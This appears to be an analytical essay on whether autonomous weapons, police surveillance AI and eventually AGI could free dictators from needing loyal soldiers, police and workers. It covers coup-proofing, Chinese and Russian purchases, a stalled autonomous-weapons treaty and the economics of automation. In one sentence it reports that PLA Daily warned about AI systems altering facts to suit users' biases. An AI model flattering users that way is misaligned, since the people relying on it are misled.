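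If the Egyptian army had consisted of robots that obeyed its generals, the generals could still have abandoned Mubarak, and the robots would have stood aside with them. Mubarak would have needed robots that took orders directly from him.

In Iran in January 2026, the forces carried out the crackdown. Machines could hardly have been more obedient in that crisis, although they might have spared the government from worrying about whether its forces would obey in the next one. Both models can explain the outcome. Many protesters wanted to end the Islamic Republic altogether, and the Revolutionary Guards could not expect a new government to keep them. In February 1979, after months of protest, the Shah's army declared itself neutral. As Geddes and colleagues recount, the new rulers arrested most of the Shah's leading officials who had not already fled abroad. His commanders had badly misjudged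 what would happen to them if they stood aside, and the Guards had little reason to repeat the mistake.

However, forces don't always stay loyal against a radical opposition. The Shah's army in Iran faced one too, and it stopped defending him. Officers act on what they expect a new government to do, and a revolution's leaders can hide their plans until they have won.

### Who would command the machines

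Replacing soldiers with machines could remove refusal in the ranks, but generals would still command the machines and could use them in a coup or refuse to deploy them. To prevent that, the ruler would also have to centralise command, so that the machines followed the ruler's orders whenever a general's conflicted with them.

Svolik's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that machines under centralised command could have saved up to 267 of the 303 leaders (88%), instead of 62, if they had also prevented every removal by insiders. Both figures are upper limits because some leaders who fell to uprisings had also lost their generals, and some insiders removed a leader without using troops. A ruler who survived one danger might also have fallen to another soon afterwards.

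Soldiers have sometimes stopped a coup by refusing to take part. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a plot against Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, where the plotters' opponents had gathered, though machines that obeyed the KGB's chain of command would have done so. The coup collapsed within three days.

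Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still threaten to remove them from "established autocrats", who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. Few dictators become established autocrats, because their allies usually have chances to stop them first. Stalin became one only after years of manoeuvring and mass purges. A ruler could become one much faster if his allies let him take central command of a machine force.

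Established autocrats still lose power, but mostly in ways that have little to do with their allies. Svolik's examples are Saddam Hussein, whom a foreign army overthrew; Muammar Gaddafi, who fell to an uprising; and Stalin, who died after a stroke. A machine force under central command could not have helped Stalin, but it could have helped Gaddafi against the uprising, and perhaps Saddam if it had been strong enough to fight the United States.

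## What authoritarian governments are building, and against whom

A regime's purchases give some clue to whom it fears, because fighting a war and preventing a coup require different machines. A ruler worried mainly about his own survival would equip the police, the interior troops and his palace guard before the regular army. He would want machines that can work in a crowded street, find one face among thousands and stop people without always killing them, and he would keep the command codes in his own office. A ruler preparing for war would buy missiles, long-range drones and unmanned submarines. Purchases for survival would also tend to follow protests and mutinies, while those for war would tend to follow a rival's new weapons.

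Many weapons purchases neither support nor refute Roff's prediction in Duck of Minerva about domestic use, because a regime would buy the same weapons for use at home or against foreign enemies. Suppose a regime worried about its own survival has a 95% chance of buying attack drones for its army within ten years, and a regime worried only about foreign enemies has a 90% chance. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely should raise the probability of the survival motive only to 51% after seeing the regime buy the drones. Armed robots in the palace guard would be much stronger evidence. If a regime worried about survival has a 60% chance of buying those, and one worried only about foreign enemies has a 10% chance, seeing them should raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

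Governments display their missiles in public but say very little about what their leaders' bodyguards carry, so a lack of public reports about robot guards is only weak evidence that rulers don't want them.

### China's army and its missing generals

On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China's armed forces should use more unmanned technology and gradually build an "intelligent military system". According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), the state news agency's account of the meeting, he called combat capability the final test of modernisation and urged the forces to meet their goals for 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Foreign governments mostly connect that date with Taiwan. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports*, the Pentagon said in 2025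 that China's leaders wanted to be able to win a conflict over the island by 2027, although US intelligence has since judged that they don't currently plan to invade that year.

All this suggests that the PLA is preparing for war, as does a review by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, which covered more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. The review describes the PLA's most ambitious aim in adopting AI as matching or overtaking the US military by mid-century. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues that the PLA no longer doubles as a garrison for suppressing China's own people, with a few exceptions such as the Hong Kong garrison and the military districts of Tibet and Xinjiang.

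But China wouldn't normally use the PLA against a crowd. It has a separate People's Armed Police for internal security, which since 2018 has answered only to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the armed forces. So the PLA could prepare only for war even if China's leaders worried a great deal about revolt.

Xi worries about the army's loyalty. In internal speeches described in Deccan Herald, he told officers cautionary stories about leaders in the Middle East and the Soviet Union who fell after their armies abandoned them. His remedy was to revive "political work", which means indoctrinating, vetting and monitoring soldiers. He also said in 2016 that he should personally handle the selection of senior and mid-ranking officers. Nothing in the speeches, as the newspaper reports them, suggests replacing soldiers with machines.

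Xi's remedy has failed by his own standard. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, China's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the Politburo expelled both men from the party and the military in September. Five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission are now empty, and the only member left besides Xi is Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

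In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026), a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University, argues that Xi's purges of commanders and his spending on military AI are responses to the same problem, which is how to keep control of an army whose competence he doesn't fully trust. In Lim's view, Xi purges commanders because he distrusts them, and spends on AI in the hope that machines can make up for the commanders he has lost.

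Part of Lim's evidence comes from *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. He searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, and based his counts on about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number that mentioned AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513.

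The number of articles containing the reassurance about commanders grew 3.4-fold, or about 19% a year, while the number of articles on AI grew 2.6-fold, or about 15% a year. The reassuring articles therefore rose from 4.7% to 6.1% of the AI articles. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. These are a fairer comparison than all AI articles, because only in them would the commander's authority naturally come up. Most of the growth in reassuring articles therefore seems to come from the newspaper writing more about AI in command, and little of it from writers making the point more often when they discussed that subject.

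The counts come from a keyword search, so they measure how often certain phrases appear rather than what each article argued. Because the newspaper prints nothing without official approval, they also can't show what officers privately believe. Lim acknowledges both limits. The articles also don't bear directly on whether China will replace its soldiers, because a commander could keep final authority over a battalion with no other people in it.

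Lim compares *PLA Daily* with a study in *Foreign Affairs* by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They found the PLA building prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. They also suggested that China's leaders might use AI advice to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. That idea gets almost no support in *PLA Daily*. Its writers argue that only a human being can bear responsibility for a war, and they defend commanders in terms of the battlefield more than 20 times as often as in terms of party control. Lim warns against making too much of that ratio, because an argument about battlefield responsibility can also protect the standing of the officer corps. Generals who expect software to take over their work can resist without staging a coup, and making such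 arguments could be one way they do it.

If Lim is right, China's survival motive for military AI differs somewhat from the one Roff described, in which a ruler buys machines because soldiers might disobey. Xi used ordinary means to remove the generals he thought disloyal, and the software would help their less experienced successors do the job. AI would then let a ruler guard against coups by promoting officers for loyalty, while losing less fighting power. He would still rely on soldiers to carry out the orders.

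The link is a conjecture, and Lim presents it partly as one ("AI may ultimately be Xi's wager"). Xi would have had good reason to buy the same systems even if he had never purged anyone, because his main rival is buying them. The empty seats may also be temporary. Dozens of second-rank officers have moved into important posts, and the security scholar James Char told The Straits Times that he expected the commission's seats to be filled at the party congress in late 2027.

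Purges could also make military software less reliable. Decision-support software relies on reports of readiness, supplies and personnel, which officers may exaggerate after watching their superiors disappear. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results. Articles in *PLA Daily* linking AI to the quality of its data rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, but Lim found none that connected bad data to fear of the purge. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that the newspaper has also warned about AI systems that alter facts to suit the user's biases. Software that works from cameras and other sensors is largely unaffected by officers' false reports, so a ruler's automated guards could recognise faces well even if his decision-support software misjudged which generals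 were loyal.

### Buying facial recognition after unrest

Purchases by Chinese police forces are better evidence of a survival motive. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares local unrest with local purchases of facial-recognition AI. It matches 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database built on news reports, with government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

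About 18 extra incidents of unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) in one quarter led to roughly 0.7 of an extra contract in the next, where the average prefecture signed 1.7. That is a rise in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations for a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

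Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues predicted local unrest each day using 18 weather measures together with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Weather conditions such as rain and thunder partly determine whether people gather, but have no obvious connection with a police budget. An increase of one standard deviation in this predicted unrest raised later purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

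They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between places would be misleading. Instead, they looked at weather that normally increases unrest and checked whether it had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter. Where police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was at least half, although cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that well-run places simply had both more technology and less unrest.

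These results are good evidence that police buy AI because of unrest, and somewhat weaker evidence that AI prevents unrest. The estimate of a quarter falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests; the rest were demands and threats. The amount of AI each place had already bought also wasn't random, even though the weather was. Beraja and colleagues say that China doesn't owe its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, after their data end, people protested against Covid restrictions in many Chinese cities despite the cameras.

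Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. This is a measured example of the partial automation that the commenter on Roff's essay imagined. The purchases also strengthened the industry. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. It also became three times as likely to start exporting.

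In Xinjiang, Chinese police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines personal data from many sources and flags people for investigation. Officers then have to question or detain those people, so the state still needs a great many police. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces the platform and five other systems from conception to use.

### Russia and Iran

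Vladimir Putin already has a force whose job is to protect his rule. He created the National Guard in 2016 out of the interior troops and riot police, put it directly under the presidency and gave the command to a former head of his bodyguard. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow, and few soldiers tried to stop it. Although the mutiny showed how risky it is for a ruler to depend on soldiers, Putin responded with conventional coup-proofing. Within days the National Guard's commander announced that it would receive tanks and other heavy weapons, all of which need crews.

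Russia has worked on autonomous weapons mainly for the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could find and choose targets by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. Jamming is enough to explain Russia's interest, because a drone that loses its radio link has to guide itself to finish the attack.

Russian police rely more on surveillance. Sfera, which Sania and colleagues also examined, matches the faces of passengers on the Moscow metro against police lists. Officers have used it to detain known protesters before they reached a demonstration. Sfera is a purchase for political control by any of the tests above, but people still carry out the detentions.

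The tests give conflicting results for Iran. The Revolutionary Guards run much of the drone programme, which fits a survival motive because they are supposed to protect the Islamic Republic from enemies at home as well as abroad. But their best-known drone, the Shahed-136, flies to coordinates entered before launch and explodes. It can hit a power station hundreds of kilometres away but would be useless for clearing protesters from a square. The basic model isn't an autonomous weapon either, because it doesn't select its own target. Iran also builds drones for sale. New Lines Institute's *As drones proliferate, authoritarian regimes profit* counts it with China and Turkey among the countries that filled the gap when the United States was reluctant to export drones.

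Iran has used drones at home mostly for surveillance. UN investigators reported in 2025 that the authorities had flown them to look for women without headscarves. In the January 2026 crackdown, the government still relied on armed men.

### Which governments acquire armed drones

Research on who acquires armed drones covers many more countries, though most of these drones are remotely piloted. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, but threats explained only part of the pattern. The ability to build advanced technology strongly affected which countries got the most sophisticated models.

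A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), covered 1994 to 2019 and found that before 2011, regime type made no significant difference to whether countries pursued or obtained armed drones. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. The study attributes the change to China, which had begun exporting armed drones. Its exports mainly helped buyers that other exporters would not supply.

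If this is right, dictators may have wanted drones all along and had nobody to buy them from, so the increase doesn't show that they became more afraid of their people. However, 2011 was the year of the Arab Spring, when several rulers lost power to popular uprisings and others had reason to fear they would be next. New supply and new fear would both raise purchases in the same years. Records of which units received the drones would help separate the two, since rulers who feared their people should have sent more of them to their guards and police.

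Before the war in Ukraine, *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann) argued that drones would rarely decide wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down, but that governments would keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents. Cheap drones have since become central to that war, so the prediction about wars between states looks too confident. The prediction about domestic use has held up better. In 2021, for example, Ethiopia's government used imported armed drones against Tigrayan forces advancing towards the capital.

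But a rebel army with trucks and artillery is much more like a foreign enemy than a crowd. Against protesters, governments have mostly used drones as cameras, as China did in Xinjiang in 2014, according to Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*. The evidence on armed drones therefore supports Roff's prediction for civil wars, but we can learn little from it about the uprisings that most worry a ruler in his capital.

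### What the machines still need people for

Machines can now watch a city, or kill people in it, with few people running them. Most police work falls between watching and killing. An officer may have to climb a staircase, search a flat, calm a drunk, separate two neighbours or hold a struggling man without injuring him, and no police force has robots that can reliably do all of that.

Haiti has come closest to policing a city with armed drones. Since March 2025, a government task force has used drones carrying explosives against the gangs that control most of Port-au-Prince, in districts the police could hardly enter. The strikes have killed gang members and bystanders, including children. People pilot the drones, and the government still needs police on the ground to hold a district.

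Some robots are designed for less violent work. In 2016 China's National University of Defense Technology presented AnBot, a patrol robot that could give electric shocks when a person triggered them by remote control. A military university building a machine for airports and streets is one sign that the government wants it to help keep power, though AnBot would work just as well against ordinary crime. Chinese police have since tried other patrol robots, usually with officers walking beside them.

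The war in Ukraine suggests one way machines might take prisoners. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its ground robots and aerial drones, which then led them to Ukrainian lines. The soldiers cooperated because they would otherwise have been blown up. A regime willing to make the same threat could probably get many protesters to walk to a police van, but it would need another way to move those who sat down and refused to go.

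Maintenance takes few people, at least for surveillance. Suppose a regime wants to keep 100 small drones over its capital day and night. If each can fly for half an hour and then needs an hour to charge at an automatic station, the regime needs 300 drones. Together they fly 2,400 hours a day. If every 50 hours of flight requires an hour of repair, the fleet needs 48 hours of repair a day, or six technicians working eight-hour shifts. Keeping one policeman at each of 100 posts around the clock would take 300 officers working the same shifts.

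Better surveillance can increase the demand for police because it gives them more people to arrest. If the drones identify 500 wanted people a day, and each arrest occupies two officers for four hours, the regime needs 500 officers working eight-hour shifts just to make the arrests. Beraja and colleagues found the opposite in China, where police hiring fell, perhaps because people who expect the police to recognise them are more likely to stay at home. That deterrence works only while people are afraid. In an uprising, when thousands no longer care whether a camera sees them, the regime would need extra officers that it had not hired.

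By late 2026, a ruler could use machines to watch his subjects with fewer people and to kill from a distance with a fairly small staff. He still needed people to patrol, search and make arrests, and if his police refused to work, he could use the machines only to film a crowd or bomb it.

### Democracies build them too

Elected governments are developing many of the same machines. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to deter China. Four of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied came from democracies. They include number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Some weaknesses appeared under both kinds of government. For example, users ignored the rules, which made human oversight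 meaningless.

If governments that can lose elections buy the same weapon about as often as governments that can't, fear of their own people isn't needed to explain why autocracies buy it. In that case, a future authoritarian leader could also inherit a machine force from the democracy he took over.

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the two capabilities that such a leader would want. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued the government. The refusal didn't stop the armed forces from turning to other suppliers, but Anthropic could argue its case in public and in court.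 A Chinese or Russian company in the same position would have little hope of succeeding at either.

### A treaty about war

In November 2026, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva extended the talks on autonomous weapons by two years without committing to binding rules. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

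Supporters of a treaty had hoped for more. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" because states now have a mandate to draw up an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

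Even a strong protocol might not cover a ruler who sent robots against demonstrators. In 2001 the convention's members extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and similar disturbances. A new protocol could set a wider scope, but its supporters would have to win agreement on that as well as on binding rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent because it forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on crowds.

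The wording of a ban would matter as much as its scope. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A rule against targeting people would cover most of the armed machines a regime could use on a crowd. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A ruler afraid of a coup would not want a weapon he couldn't stop, so he could sign such a ban without giving up anything he planned to use.

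*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would threaten the right to life in peacetime policing as well as in war. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, and a machine would struggle to judge whether someone is dangerous or to talk them down. The report argues that these weapons would also threaten the right to peaceful assembly, because people may stay away from a protest if a machine might misread what they do there. Most governments, including many that shoot protesters, already have a legal duty to respect these rights, so the legal gap is smaller than the scope of the weapons convention suggests, and enforcement is a much larger problem.

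Export controls might do more. A treaty could ban making or selling the weapons, as the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines does, whether the buyer meant to use them in a war or at home. The increase in armed drones among non-democracies after 2011 suggests that many regimes buy what others are willing to sell them. But China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty, and regimes that build their own machines would not need to buy them.

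## When a ruler stops needing his people's work

A ruler has to pay for his machines, and in most countries nearly all the money comes from people's work. This gives people some power even over a government with perfectly obedient guards. If enough people stop working or work badly, the government will run short of money, electricity and spare parts. To end this dependence, the ruler would need technology much more capable than armed drones.

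Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people do, would end it. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening to revolt. A government that wants productive taxpayers builds schools, roads and fair courts. If AI brought in the money instead, the government would have no economic reason to go on building them. (Drexler's state that kills the people it no longer needs is the extreme version of this fear.)

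### What a ruler needs people for

For labour to lose its value to a ruler, machines have to do the tasks he depends on, including building and repairing other machines. A country could automate its farms, mines and offices and still depend completely on human mechanics. If each machine has a 1% chance of breaking down each day and nobody repairs it, about half will have stopped after 69 days.

The income from the machines also has to reach the ruler. Factories could run without workers and still leave him poor if foreigners owned them and took the profits abroad. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect AI companies to become a source of revenue like oil. But a state that taxes mainly companies can still need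 its people's work. China collects far more from companies than from personal income tax, yet it depends heavily on its workers because they staff those companies. A better warning sign would be companies that pay a lot of tax and employ hardly anyone.

A ruler with plenty of money may still need soldiers. In 2024 the city of Moscow offered 1.9 million roubles, then about $22,000, to each man who signed up to fight in Ukraine. Russia has large oil and gas revenues, but it was losing soldiers faster than it could replace them with drones.

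Lastly, the ruler has to be able to do without his people's spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). If most people lost their wages to machines, many companies would lose their customers and stop paying tax, which could hurt a ruler badly for some years. In the long run, he depends on this spending less than it seems. Suppose he gives a family 100 and they spend it in shops he owns. He gets his money back but loses the goods, and the factories could have made something he wanted instead, such as more robots.

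Qatar needs workers, but very few of them have to be its own citizens. Foreigners make up about nineteen in twenty of its workers, and it can deport any who strike. The state gets its income mainly from gas. A ruler may also stop needing his people as police and soldiers before he stops needing their work, or the other way round. A regime that automated its police before its factories would have workers who couldn't revolt but could still work badly. If it automated its factories first, it would face a large idle population, and its soldiers might sympathise with them.

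Rulers who need their people's work have not always treated them well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in public education and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. But rulers who needed simpler work often forced people to do it, as Stalin did in the labour camps. Skilled mental work is harder to force, but AI is taking it over faster than robots are taking over manual work. So a half-automated regime might still need a lot of labour, but mainly the kind that guards can force people to do.

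### What a strike would cost

Suppose people's work yields 60% of a government's revenue, which is about the share of American GDP that goes to workers. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 30% of its revenue. Few governments could bear that for long. If work yields only 5% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 2.5%. The strikers lose all their wages in both cases, so a ruler who loses 2.5% can wait until they go back to work.

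This arithmetic treats each worker's contribution as separate from everyone else's, but one missing step can stop everything that depends on it. Suppose making a product takes twenty steps, and machines do all but one. The people who do that step may receive only 5% of the revenue, but if half of them stop work, output falls by 50%, not 2.5%, until the ruler finds a way round them. A few hundred people who control the electricity grid could do more damage than millions of shop assistants.

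In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo builds an economic model around such bottlenecks. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the supply of that work grows too or its price rises without limit. He suggests energy, logistics, scientific research, policing and national security as examples. He calls other work supplementary, and thinks this might include hospitality, the arts, customer support and even the work of judges.

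Restrepo's main result is that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is a bottleneck, output then becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. People and computers now add to each other's output instead of multiplying it. If half the people stop, the economy loses half of A × H and nothing else. So the simple sum, 2.5% of revenue in the example, is correct at the end of the process and much too low before that.

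The people who do the last tasks to be automated could even become more powerful for a while. Restrepo expects large temporary wage premiums for workers whose tasks machines can't yet do, if software improves in jumps while computing power is plentiful. A ruler would then depend on a shrinking group of people, each with more bargaining power, much as he would depend on the engineers of his machine force. He would have equally good reasons to include them in his winning coalition and to fund research that made them unnecessary.

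### Wages without bargaining power

A worker's wage depends on what it would cost to replace one more hour of his work, while workers' bargaining power depends on what would happen if a great many of them stopped at once. The two usually rise and fall together, but in Restrepo's model they do not.

Suppose an AI system needs $10 worth of computing power to do an hour of bookkeeping. Nobody will pay a human bookkeeper more than $10 an hour, but an employer who pays $9 saves $1, so bookkeepers keep their jobs. If they strike, the employer switches to the AI and loses $1 for every $9 the strikers lose. If the economy grows a hundredfold while the limit on their wage stays at $10, labour's share of income falls towards zero even though nobody's pay has fallen.

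The result assumes that AGI exists and that computing power is abundant, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, their comments on the model. Restrepo takes AGI to mean that computers can do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work through machines. If people can do even one bottleneck task that no amount of computing power can reproduce, they keep their leverage over the ruler.

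The old economic principle of comparative advantage seems to protect workers better than this. A country that is better at making everything still gains from trade, because time spent on one product is time lost for another. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which AGIs are as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. An AGI would always have something better to do than the work people can do, so it might still gain from trading with them.

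Restrepo accepts that comparative advantage would keep people working, but he denies that AI would leave any essential task entirely to them. If it did, the supply of everything else would keep growing while the supply of that task stayed fixed, and the shortage would soon make the task worth automating. When one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, it makes both products and so sets their relative prices. People would therefore earn a wage but have very little power to bargain over it.

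Fortune (2026) emphasised a more comforting part of the model: much of today's work may never be important enough to justify the computing power needed to automate it. A hotel porter, for example, might keep his job indefinitely. But a ruler could also ignore a porters' strike, because their work matters too little.

The wages themselves might not be enough to live on. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise people could earn more by setting up a zone without AI and working as they do now. He concedes that this argument fails if they also need scarce things, such as land and energy, that the AI economy is competing for. If a robot can do a labourer's work for the hoped-for $1 an hour, the labourer can earn at most $8 in an eight-hour day, even if his rent has risen.

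Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. They distinguish it from relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, while their influence over the economy and the state fades. Either would free a ruler from strikes. Relative disempowerment might suit him better, because comfortable people have less reason to sabotage the equipment that villagers and city-dwellers can still reach.

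### Concessions and the threat of revolt

Rulers have also made concessions because their people could overthrow them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that European elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century mainly because of this threat. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, opposed universal suffrage and told parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

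In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can revolt only in some years. The elite gives the poor nothing in the other years. When a revolt is possible, the elite may offer money, but the poor know the payments can stop as soon as the danger passes. Giving them the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes themselves, even in years when they can't revolt.

The promise of money may fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a successful revolution would give each poor person 3 a year for ever, and the elite can pay each of them at most 5 a year. Suppose also that people value income at 10% less for each year they have to wait for it. The revolution is then worth 30 in total to each poor person. If the poor can threaten revolt every year, they can expect 5 every year, which is worth 50, so they accept the money. If they can threaten revolt only one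 year in ten, they can expect 5 now and an average of 0.5 a year afterwards, which is worth 9.5. They would do better to revolt, so the elite has to offer them the vote.

Frequent threats can therefore produce welfare without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a democracy only in 1919. They apply similar reasoning to South Korea and Taiwan, which redistributed land when they feared that communism would spread and stayed authoritarian for decades.

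The British evidence is more mixed than Grey's remark suggests. Aidt and Franck measured the threat of revolution in each constituency before the 1832 reform and found that political violence affected the general election of 1831, which made the reform possible. But when members of parliament voted on the bill, they responded to demonstrations, meetings and petitions rather than to violence. This only partly contradicts the theory, since one reason peaceful pressure can work is that politicians wonder what will follow if they ignore it.

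In the model, a machine force that could defeat any uprising would make a revolution worth nothing, so the elite would never have to concede anything. This holds even if the ruler still needs his people's work, because the threat of revolution does not depend on their work. Workers could strike for higher pay, but they could not threaten to overthrow him if he refused to share power.

Armies may have given ordinary men another claim on the state. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied why the armies of thirteen great powers grew so large and then shrank between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, soldiers mostly had to live off the land they marched through, and an army of a million would soon have starved. France moved large numbers of troops by rail in 1859, and wars from then on involved much bigger armies, sometimes a tenth of the whole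 population. Armies shrank after about 1970, as accurate long-range weapons made huge numbers of soldiers less useful.

Some countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War, when they most needed soldiers. Onorato and colleagues were explaining the size of armies, and they considered political rights only as a rival explanation for why states could raise so many men. Their work therefore doesn't show that technology spread the vote by creating a need for mass armies, or that machines could now undo both changes. The end of conscription also counts against a simple reversal. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973 and France phased out conscription between 1997 and 2001, and none of them took away the vote. Once people have rights, they can use them to defend those rights, whether or not the army still needs them. But an authoritarian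 regime that has never granted such rights would not have to take them away.

### Oil states as a test

Some governments already rely mainly on income that hardly depends on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states and have argued for decades over whether such income keeps dictators in power.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, so people make fewer demands, and that it also pays for strong security forces. He also suggested that oil makes a country richer without the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

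Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo came to the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil-rich countries might have been prone to dictatorship before anyone found oil there, so they compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became slightly less so.

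Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took control of the oil. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after this change. If they are right, a resource helps a dictator mainly when he receives the income from it. In an automated economy, who owns the data centres and robots would then matter at least as much as what they can do.

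Oil also seems to do more to preserve dictatorships than to destroy established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

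Dictatorships with similar incomes have given their people very different lives. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money.

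Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats against the ruler. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power during a Marxist rebellion in the province of Dhofar and needed to win people over. Their explanation is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Germany, and it suggests that an oil ruler with an unbeatable machine force would have less reason to win people over. Drago and Laine draw that conclusion and add that any regime that buys off its people can later go back to repressing them.

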